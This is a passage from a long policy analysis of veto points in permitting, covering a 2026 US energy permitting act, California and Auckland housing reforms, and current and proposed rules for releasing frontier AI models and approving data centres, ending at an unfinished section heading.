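Democratic leaders in the House objected that the act "eliminates judicial review". *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (Inquisitr, 2026) points out that the act only restricts review, but a ruling is worth much less if it comes when the project is already half built. In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (Sankar, 2026), a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice argues that without real remedies, nobody can enforce NEPA against an agency acting in bad faith. Bookbinder expects agencies to put minimal effort into their studies, but concedes that judges had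 already become reluctant to cancel permits, because the agency usually reaches the same decision again.

Congress also wanted fewer and shorter studies. As introduced, the bill let an agency combine several categorical exclusions to cover one project, and accept an equivalent state or tribal review in place of its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). It also required every federal agency involved to accept the lead agency's decision on the level of review a project needs. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures again. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), from IFP, a think tank that supports the act, notes that it writes public comment into the statute. That matters more now that people who miss the comment period cannot sue.

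Applicants can ask a court to enforce the deadlines for a review. The October version of the bill also required senior managers responsible for an overdue review to spend at least half their working week on it, and barred the head of the agency from traveling more than 25 miles on official business until it was finished. These penalties gave officials a personal reason to hurry, but the bill exempted the secretary of defense, whose department had ignored its own deadlines for checking wind farms.

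States also lose some power. To refuse a water-quality certificate, as New York did with the Constitution Pipeline, a state now needs "clear and convincing evidence". For some gas and transmission projects, it must also decide within nine months. The day before Trump signed the act, the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule to narrow these state reviews (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

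### Permits that outlast presidents

The offshore wind farms that the government halted in 2025 already had their permits. Under the new act, agencies can no longer revoke or materially change most federal permits in effect on or after 6 November 2026. Groetzinger (2026) explains the penalties in *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*, a press release from a conservation group. A developer who proves that an agency acted in bad faith can recover 25% to 50% of its development and construction costs. For a project as expensive as Revolution Wind, that would be $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion. A developer can claim 50% to 100% of expected construction costs by proving that an administration intentionally refused or delayed permits for the developer's industry more often than in the previous ten years.

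This is a serious answer to the problem of a single federal office turning hostile, but it also protects mines, pipelines and oil wells. Congress has in effect transferred a veto from future officials to permit holders. Bookbinder considers the protection the worst part of the bill, because agencies could never make a permit stricter, whatever they later learned about the harm. Conservation groups worry about the permits that the current administration will issue before it leaves office.

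### Power lines and data centres

Since 2005 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has had limited authority to approve transmission lines that states would not. It could use this authority only in corridors designated by the Energy Department, and early attempts failed in court. A Senate permitting bill would abolish the corridors and let the commission issue permits in the public interest, according to *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting* (DiGangi, 2026). The bill would also end existing utilities' federal right to build new lines before competitors can bid.

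St. John (2026), in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*, explains that a developer can turn to the commission if a state has neither approved nor rejected a line within a year. That should help when regulators delay a decision. It may do less for a line like Grain Belt Express, which Missouri rejected twice. A stronger commission also would not have settled the federal agencies' disputes over the route of SunZia, a line Heinrich often cites as a reason for the act.

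A less contentious provision exempts "reconductoring", or hanging new, higher-capacity cables along an existing route, where agencies have already studied the effects, from NEPA review. A 2024 report from Berkeley and the think tank GridLab found that widespread reconductoring could quadruple the rate at which the grid gains capacity by 2035.

Utilities will have to charge data centres more for transmission and use the money to lower other customers' charges. The consultants' report *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could raise $55 billion, $35 billion more than data centres might otherwise pay. New data centres must also either have a plan to pay for the generation and power lines they require or build their own supply. These rules compensate people who might otherwise have wanted to block a data centre, without giving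 anyone the power to do so. However, the money goes to electricity customers generally and not to the neighbours.

### Who backed it and who objected

Geman reports that oil and gas companies, renewable energy developers, manufacturers and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, lobbied for the act. This was an unusual mix of supporters, and each group got something. Oil companies wanted limits on lawsuits, while wind and solar developers wanted more power lines and permits that a president could not cancel. Republicans could not pass the act alone, because most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. In the House, 46 Democrats and one independent joined 202 Republicans in voting for it.

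Senator Joe Manchin's attempts at permitting reform failed in 2022 and 2024. By 2026, AI was driving up demand for electricity, and the administration's treatment of wind farms had shown Democrats that a discretionary permit could be used against projects they liked. Democrats were also about to take control of Congress. Some of them wanted to wait for a better bill in January, while others thought a Republican president would not sign a better one, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist*.

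Tribal groups objected mainly to changes in the National Historic Preservation Act, which requires agencies to consider harm to historic places, including sites sacred to tribes. According to Groetzinger, an agency can now decide which area a project affects before it consults any tribe, and can proceed if a tribe does not reply within 30 days. IFP stresses that the bill also makes consultation a legal duty. But a tribal office with a few staff may receive notices from many agencies, so a missed deadline is weak evidence that the tribe has no objection. The senators made some changes in response, but several tribal groups still opposed the bill. Seventeen Democratic state attorneys general also opposed it, over its effect on the powers of states and tribes.

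Most large environmental groups wanted the transmission provisions but thought they would have to give up too much in return. The Natural Resources Defense Council's modelling found that these provisions could have "real but modest" climate benefits, and three other research groups also expected lower emissions. The disagreement is therefore largely about what else will get built, and about damage to water and wildlife that emissions models do not measure. The critics also have a fair complaint about procedure, since a law that restricts public review passed without a committee hearing and the House allowed no amendments.

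### California: cottages, emergency powers and a budget

Housing reformers have more often tried to remove officials' discretion over approvals. One method is preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. California used it for accessory dwelling units, which are second, smaller homes on the same plot as a house, such as garden cottages or converted garages. The state told its cities to allow them in 1982, but cities could still demand large plots, extra parking and high fees, and owners built few. Laws in force from 2017 made cities approve any unit that met state standards, without a hearing. After some cities found new ways to obstruct the units, further laws in 2020 set a 60-day deadline for decisions and abolished minimum plot sizes.

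California YIMBY, a group that campaigned for the laws, counted more than 80,000 permits for accessory units between 2016 and 2022. By 2022, these units made up nearly one in five of the homes that the state's cities permitted. The count overstates new homes somewhat, because some owners were legalising units that already existed. Still, hardly any other housing reform has been followed by such a clear change. The laws gave the right to build to homeowners, who usually dominate the opposition at hearings. Neighbours lost the chance to object at a hearing, and perhaps some parking.

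Los Angeles changed its rules for affordable housing much faster. In December 2022 Karen Bass, in her first week as mayor, used emergency powers to order planners to approve fully affordable buildings within 60 days if the buildings met the written rules. The news site CalMatters reported in early 2024 that developers had since submitted plans for more than 16,000 affordable homes, more than the city had approved in the previous three years combined. Many of these developers asked for no public subsidy. Because the figure counts planned homes, and high interest rates made loans hard to get, it is better evidence that the old process had discouraged applications than that the homes will be built.

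Bass soon narrowed the fast track. In 2023 she excluded areas zoned for single-family houses, which make up most of the city's residential land. In 2024 she also excluded historic districts and sites where a project would replace a larger rent-controlled building. There was good reason to protect the tenants of those buildings, because the fast track had removed the hearing at which they could object to losing their homes.

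The 2025 exemption from CEQA covers housing on sites of up to 20 acres in built-up areas, provided it fits local zoning. Similar proposals had stalled for years. Governor Gavin Newsom got this one through by making the state budget depend on it, so legislators could not reject the exemption without also rejecting the budget. Opponents can no longer sue over a building's environmental study, though the law still requires checks for contaminated soil and consultation with tribes. The exemption has been in force for 17 months, and the average project in Ward and Schlake's California sample took 28 months to reach construction, so it is too early to count finished homes. Proposition 45 was the 2026 attempt to go further.

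### What happened in Auckland

Auckland, New Zealand, is the most studied example of rezoning. In 2016 the city allowed denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land. Annual permits for new homes rose from about 10,000 to more than 20,000 in five years.

*The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland* (Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips, 2023) compared areas where the city had relaxed zoning rules with areas where it had not. It estimated that the reform led to 21,808 extra permits in five years, equal to about 4% of the city's homes. Some of the increase may have been construction that moved from one area to the other, so the study also used earlier trends to project how much would have been built in each area without the reform.

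In *The Auckland Myth* (2023), the economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm replied that the result depends on that projection. Permits were already recovering from a slump before 2016. Suppose a city's annual permits had risen from 4,000 to 5,000 to 6,250 over two years. Extending the average increase of 1,125 a year gives about 11,900 permits five years later, while extending the 25% growth rate gives about 19,100. If the city then issues 19,000 permits that year, the reform appears to have added about 7,100 under the first projection and essentially none under the second.

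The criticism makes the size of the effect uncertain, but it does not explain very well why construction grew mostly in the rezoned areas and consisted largely of terraced houses and other attached homes that the old rules had restricted there. A later study by Greenaway-McGrevy estimated that six years after the rezoning, rents for three-bedroom homes were 26% to 33% lower than they would otherwise have been. That estimate deserves less confidence than the finding about construction because it compares Auckland with other parts of New Zealand, none of which is close to its size.

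The deadlock broke because the national government had changed who made zoning decisions. In 2010 it merged Auckland's eight local authorities into one council, and it later created an independent panel to hear objections to the new zoning plan. Under pressure from homeowners, the council withdrew its own proposals for more density in early 2016. The panel recommended more density anyway, and the council accepted most of its advice that August. Opponents could generally appeal the accepted recommendations only on points of law. The council also dropped a proposed control on demolishing houses built before 1944.

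### Does reform take decades?

Fukuyama predicted in *America in decay* that American institutions would keep decaying until an external shock produced a coalition for reform. The 2026 act partly fits this prediction, since it followed a surge in electricity demand and a rise in fuel prices during a war with Iran. But California's accessory dwelling laws and Auckland's plan followed years of rising house prices, with no sudden shock. A system with many veto points can therefore reform itself.

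How long reform took depends on the starting date. Congress took 55 years after *Calvert Cliffs* to restrict what judges can do about a poor environmental study. California took 53 years after *Friends of Mammoth* to exempt most infill housing from environmental review, and 34 years to turn its first law on accessory dwellings into one that worked. But few politicians were pursuing reform for much of that time. The federal reform took four years from Manchin's first bill, and Auckland's took six years from the merger of its councils. Bills to allow taller housing near California's railway stations failed in 2018 and 2020 before one passed in 2025.

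Each of the faster reforms relied on an authority that could bypass the existing veto players, such as a national government, a governor with a budget to sign or a mayor with emergency powers. The Senate had no such authority, so it had to negotiate a trade. Reforms that one person can order are also easier to undo. A mayor can narrow her own directive, as Bass did, or a predecessor's, but repealing the 2026 act would require a majority in both houses and either a president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

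## Who can stop an AI model or a data centre today

In 2026 Congress loosened the review of energy projects but created no review for AI models. No American law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). Even so, federal officials decided in June 2026 who could use two such models. The data centres where companies train and run frontier models need approval from many of the same bodies as a block of flats or a wind farm.

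Rules for AI models differ mainly in when, if ever, an authority can step in. A disclosure rule requires a company to publish or report something but lets it proceed. An audit has an outsider check whether the company did what it promised. A stop order lets an authority halt an activity that otherwise needs no permission. Under prior approval, which nuclear reactors need, the company must get permission before it proceeds.

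| Rule | Type | Who can invoke it | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Disclosure | State attorney general, by suing for a fine | The developer, in court |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Disclosure | State attorney general | The developer, in court |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Disclosure and audit | State attorney general | The developer, in court |
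| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary on paper, close to prior approval in practice | Federal security and commerce officials | No published procedure |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary audit | Nobody | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Disclosure and stop order | European Commission | The developer, in the EU's courts |
| China's generative AI rules (since August 2023) | Prior approval for public services | Internet regulator | The company, in principle |

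### Three state laws without a veto

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law mainly requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A report on each new model must appear by the day of release, but nobody has to approve it.

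The fine under California's law is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of the large developers. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so the law has no equivalent of the CEQA lawsuit that a neighbour can bring against a block of flats. A developer can be fined for breaking its own published rules, such as a rule against releasing models above a certain level of risk. But it can rewrite a rule as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

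New York came closer to creating a veto. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had that clause removed in negotiations, and the final law largely follows California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

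Illinois legislators built on both laws. Fortune (2026) reports that developers there must also hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies. An unfavourable audit would embarrass a company and might help the attorney general prove a violation, but the auditor cannot delay a release.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the shared focus on published safety frameworks as a sign of an emerging consensus, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts take the same approach. President Trump has tried to discourage such laws, and in December 2025 he ordered officials to withhold some broadband money from states that enforce AI rules the administration considers onerous. Withholding money puts pressure on a state but does not cancel its law, which only Congress or a court can do.

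### A voluntary framework that companies obey

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 was a response to AI models that had become very good at finding weaknesses in software. It set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

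Trump's executive order on AI oversight creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to the clause quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Earlier, though, some officials had compared the plan to a Food and Drug Administration for AI, Tech Policy Press reports.

Within weeks the government was acting much like a licensing office. It had OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI complied but objected to this as a long-term arrangement. On the same day, Stratfor reports, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had cleared its Mythos 5 cybersecurity model for a small set of approved organisations. The administration had already revoked public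 access to Fable, another Anthropic model, over security fears, according to *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026).

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were taking over decisions about access to these models from the companies. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. That may be legally correct, but a company that sells to the government and depends on its export rules can hardly treat its requests as optional. Think tanks that seldom agree on regulation interpreted the events similarly. The Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours faster technological progress, had predicted "involuntary" preapproval when Trump signed the order. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*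 calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

So far this veto point has caused delay and restricted access, and both companies have since released more capable models to the public. Its effects are hard to assess further because the rules are secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished the framework in August but had still not released it in September. In October, Conner (2026) could not establish which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it (*The Many Open Questions*).

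A developer that appealed would therefore struggle to show that officials had broken their own rules, whereas the wind farm developers could point to published deadlines. The Commerce Department's role in the Mythos 5 decision also suggests that some of the leverage came from export controls. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law the wind farm developers relied on.

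The White House has also asked for audits. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

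In December the six companies agreed that by the end of the month each is to have a team that monitors model safety, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet every deadline and release several models before the first audit report.

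### Brussels can stop a model, Beijing has to admit it

The European Union's AI Act lets a company release a general-purpose model without prior approval. The developer must keep technical documents and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

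Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test the model itself or appoint experts to test it. If it finds a serious problem, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the market. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a warning, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its developer, but only the Commission can enforce the duties.

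The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, so a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. A developer can challenge an order or a fine in the EU's General Court, but filing the case does not suspend the order unless the court agrees. An American developer who is sued over a permit often has to wait for the case to end, while in Europe the company that sues would have to wait.

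China is the clearest case of prior approval. Its 2023 rules require a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers almost any public chatbot. Under official standards, the company first tests its own model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. Most of the content the standards prohibit is political, discriminatory, commercially unfair or harmful to individuals. Local officials of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, then run their own tests, and the national office makes the final decision.

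On paper this is a registration, but the free-market James Madison Institute argues that officials turned it into a licensing regime and now hold a veto over which AI products citizens can use. That description fits, since a company cannot legally offer a service to the public unless it is registered. But the process has not led to paralysis, as the regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Companies can also develop models and use them internally without registering. Chinese law offers general ways to contest an official decision, but a company has little reason to try them when it will need the same regulator's approval for its next model.

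### What Congress might add

Several proposals would give American officials formal power to block a model. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would create | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune) | Duty of care, and power to block a release | No published text; talks had stalled by late September |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Disclosure rule that overrides some state laws | Discussion draft, June |
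| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Disclosure and audits; the revised text adds power to block | Introduced in July and sent to committee; since revised |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Prior approval | Announced in early December |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government testing, stop orders and power to block | Discussion draft, early December |
| Ban Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 | Prior approval for advanced development | Introduced in the House |

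The Senate draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By 29 September, the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Senator Ted Cruz said a committee could take up a bill only after the November election, in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress.

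In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan began with a disclosure rule. Their 269-page draft would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers that broke the rules could have owed up to $1 million a day. For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies develop models, but not those on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the California, New York and Illinois laws to be "federalized". Safety groups objected that Congress would turn the states' minimum standards into a national maximum.

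Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It uses the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations, and places more duties on larger developers (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a model. The largest would also have to hire an outside verifier licensed by a Commerce Department official. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*).

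The proposals became much stricter after that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a newsletter that welcomes tougher rules, covers Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. A company could therefore satisfy the federal regulator and still have to meet a state's additional requirements. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill.

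Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the developers used them internally. The commerce secretary could block a release, and could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given level of human oversight, which might let them ban AI research that no human directs. Most of these powers would start only after 18 months, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

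The Ban Superintelligence Act would intervene earlier still, by requiring permission for advanced development as well as for release. Any such rule must define what requires permission. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that tidies up a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best result. Both are everyday tasks in AI companies. A definition broad enough to cover the dangerous cases would also give an official discretion over routine work.

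All of these bills and drafts lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control Congress, and the sponsors can reintroduce the proposals. But as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a president who wants a light touch can still veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding him takes two thirds of both houses, and a bill with one Republican sponsor is far from having that support. The administration already vets releases without a vote in Congress.

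### Data centres already need permission

A data centre has neighbours, so it is subject to planning law regardless of what Congress does about AI models. The national framework the White House proposed in March 2026 would have overridden state rules on AI development but not local zoning, according to Reason (2026).

A developer who wants to build a large data centre on farmland usually starts by asking the county to rezone the land. This approval is discretionary, and elected officials vote on it after a public hearing. Some places once let developers skip that step. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, allowed them by right in many business districts until March 2025. Its supervisors then added a veto point by requiring a hearing and a vote for each new data centre.

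A local government can adopt a moratorium, a temporary ban on new applications while it writes rules. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025, after residents learned of a plan for a data centre near the wells that supply the city's water. Such a ban has a sensible purpose, since many zoning codes do not mention data centres. But it stops good and bad projects alike, and officials can extend it.

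A court can cancel an approval if opponents find a legal defect. Prince William County, also in Virginia, voted in December 2023 to rezone about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas battlefield for one of the largest data centre complexes in the world. In August 2025 a judge cancelled the rezoning because the county had not advertised the public hearing properly, and the developers appealed.

Environmental review is more uneven. A data centre on private land seldom needs a federal impact statement, although one in California may fall under CEQA. Backup generators and on-site power plants usually need an air permit. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre for about a year without an air permit, on the grounds that they were temporary. The county health department permitted 15 turbines in July 2025, over objections from residents of nearby Black neighbourhoods. These neighbourhoods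 already had some of the city's worst air, so residents had good reason to want the review before the turbines started.

The wait for electricity can matter more than any of these permits. The utility has to study whether its lines and power stations can serve the site, and state regulators often have to approve the terms. As with wind and solar farms, many of the requests are speculative. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area, stopped accepting new data centres in 2023 because it had requests for some 30 gigawatts. In 2025 regulators let it require data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. The requests fell to about 13 gigawatts without anyone refusing a project.

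### Counting blocked projects

Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, tracks disputes through news reports, public records and opponents' announcements, and adds up developers' announced investment. It found $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in roughly the next three months. The later figure covers 20 projects, an average of $4.9 billion each, so a few very large sites can change the total a lot.

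Heatmap Pro, a data service run by the publisher of Heatmap News, used press reports and public records to identify at least 25 data centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Most of the cancellations came in the second half of the year. Since opposition was still growing when both counts ended, the totals for 2026 are probably higher.

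The cancellation count is the better measure of vetoes, because "blocked or delayed" combines projects that wait six months with projects that are abandoned, and developers announce investment figures partly as advertising. Projects may also be cancelled for other reasons, such as a missing tenant or an unaffordable power connection. A refusal may also fail to stop a project. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data centre, mainly over its use of water and power. A count made that month would have listed the project as blocked, but the developer kept the site, which the surrounding county had already rezoned, and switched to a cooling system that uses far less water.

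Residents most often complain about water, electricity bills, noise and the loss of farmland. Solid evidence supports the complaint about bills. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving enough power for 2025–26. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it. The 2026 permitting act makes data centres pay more of such costs. Water use depends on the design, and air cooling saves water but generally needs more electricity.

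Many residents also resent secrecy. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may learn of a project only shortly before the vote, and may not be told which company will use it. A data centre employs few people once it is built, which leaves tax revenue as the main local benefit. Some county officials find that persuasive. Loudoun County gets well over a third of its property tax revenue from data centres, so homeowners there pay lower rates.

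None of these local bodies examines what the computers will do. A county can reject a building because its fans are too loud, but it lacks the expertise to judge whether a model trained there could help someone attack a power grid. A refusal also wouldn't prevent the model from being built, since the company can train it in another county, state or country. Local vetoes can make computing power scarcer and more expensive for everyone, including companies doing medical research, but they cannot target a dangerous model.

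## Would AI safety rules accumulate veto points?

Few of the rules now in force let anyone stop an AI model. NEPA did not mention lawsuits when Congress passed it, but opponents of projects later used it to sue, and some writers on AI policy expect today's modest AI rules to acquire veto points in a similar way. Others reply that NEPA is the wrong comparison, or that having no rules would be worse.

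### The prediction

Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, proposed in 2025 that people assessing AI bills should presume "procedure-induced paralysis". He meant that requirements that each seem harmless can together slow development to a crawl. His examples were an audit requirement in New York's RAISE bill, the reporting duties in Colorado's AI Act, and a Vermont proposal for a new oversight body. He expected start-ups and developers of AI for public purposes to give up, move to another state or sell themselves to a larger company, and nobody would be able to count the inventions lost as a result.

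Audits and reports cost money but do not stop a model, so these examples are better evidence of expense than of a veto. The argument is incomplete without a step in which a duty to report becomes a chance to block a model.

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, tried to supply that step. He treats NEPA as roughly the best result AI safety campaigners could hope for. The environmental movement of the 1970s won some of the most powerful laws ever passed, and those laws now obstruct clean energy. Tabarrok blames the incentives of governments, which rarely look past the next election, compete with other countries, and favour small, organised groups. He expects those incentives to redirect whatever campaigners win. When OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, testified to Congress in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then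 suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind.

Adelman found that few wind and solar projects have needed a comprehensive NEPA review, so Tabarrok overstates the law's effect on clean energy when he writes that it exempts oil and gas but not solar or wind farms. His nuclear example is harder to dispute, because governments did regulate civilian reactors strictly while they raced each other to build warheads. AI law could likewise be stricter for civilian uses than for government ones. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

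The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn expressed similar worries through fiction in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In one story, an engineer suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. Her manager tells her to work instead on the model's slight trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator will not approve it until she fixes that. The regulator's rules were written before the technique that frightens her existed. In another story, officials grant computing time to defence contractors but refuse it to a small group that studies how models work inside, although Congress created the agency to support such research. In a third, American researchers move to India and Australia after a ban. In a fourth, a licence requirement eliminates freely available models and leaves three companies running most of the economy.

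1a3orn offers these as patterns, some mutually exclusive, and does not expect all of them to happen. A count of blocked projects would miss the failure in the engineer's story, since her model is presumably approved eventually.

### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation already know how often it goes wrong. He thinks building advanced AI without rules is even more dangerous, and compares regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. He does not want more regulation in general. At a minimum, he would make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they think them safe, which would add no veto point. At most, he would move all research on human-level AI into a United Nations project whose members vote on each major training run, which would create a veto point for every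 large model.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, distrusted arguments that a risky remedy is acceptable because the alternative is worse. He thought strong controls on AI might cause a catastrophe, either because they would lead to totalitarian government or because officials would handle the technical problem worse than companies would.

Another participant, Matthew Barnett, quantified the harm of delay. About 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, a one-year pause would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of the delay. Kokotajlo expected a well-timed pause to cut that chance by more than ten percentage points. Barnett put the total risk at not much above 10% and doubted that a pause could remove most of it. They therefore disagreed more about how dangerous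 the technology is and how useful a pause would be than about how governments behave.

One reader asked why anyone who finds governments short-sighted would trust companies with the long term. Tabarrok replied that a farmer about to retire still looks after the soil, because poor soil would lower the price of the farm. This argument holds for ordinary losses but not for the disasters at issue. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose at most $500 billion, a tenth of the damage.

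Other critics asked why NEPA was the right comparison rather than the Clean Air Act, the ban on leaded petrol or the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, all of which worked. Tabarrok agreed that campaigning for specific rules is better than campaigning for regulation in general, but thought fear of AI would also increase support for bad rules.

The Clean Air Act also has veto points, since a new factory may need a permit before construction and citizens can sue polluters. But it limits pollutants that instruments can measure, so a company can prove that it has complied. NEPA requires an agency to look hard enough at environmental effects, and often only a judge can settle whether it did. AI safety has few measurements as dependable as those used for air pollution. NEPA is therefore a fairer comparison than critics of the analogy allow for laws that require a developer to show it has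 been careful.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) is sceptical of most AI regulation but defends the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, and California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Both bills applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on training, let those companies choose their own safeguards, and capped the penalties. They also barred private lawsuits, to prevent the kind of litigation that neighbours bring against housing. Salib answers that the complaints Frazier and others had made about vague terms, overstretched officials and compliance costs would apply to any law.

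He also expected states to copy a good law because writing an incompatible one takes more work. So far he has been right. New York's final act largely follows California's, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the first House draft closely followed the state laws.

### Five conditions

Whether AI rules would accumulate veto points depends on whether the mechanisms that added them in housing and energy would also operate in AI governance, so general predictions about government cannot settle the question.

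| Mechanism | Earlier example | What would have to be true in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate approvals | HS2's 8,276 consents | Several bodies can each refuse a model, and none has to accept another's verdict |
| Lawsuits by outsiders | CEQA suits over flats | Someone other than the developer can challenge a release, and the case delays it |
| Unequal blame | Drug reviewers | Officials suffer for approving a harmful model but not for holding up a useful one |
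| Open-ended standard | ALARA in nuclear plants | The law never tells a developer when a model is safe enough |
| Groups that profit | Owners of taxi permits | Auditors, established developers or professions would lose money if the review ended |

### Separate approvals

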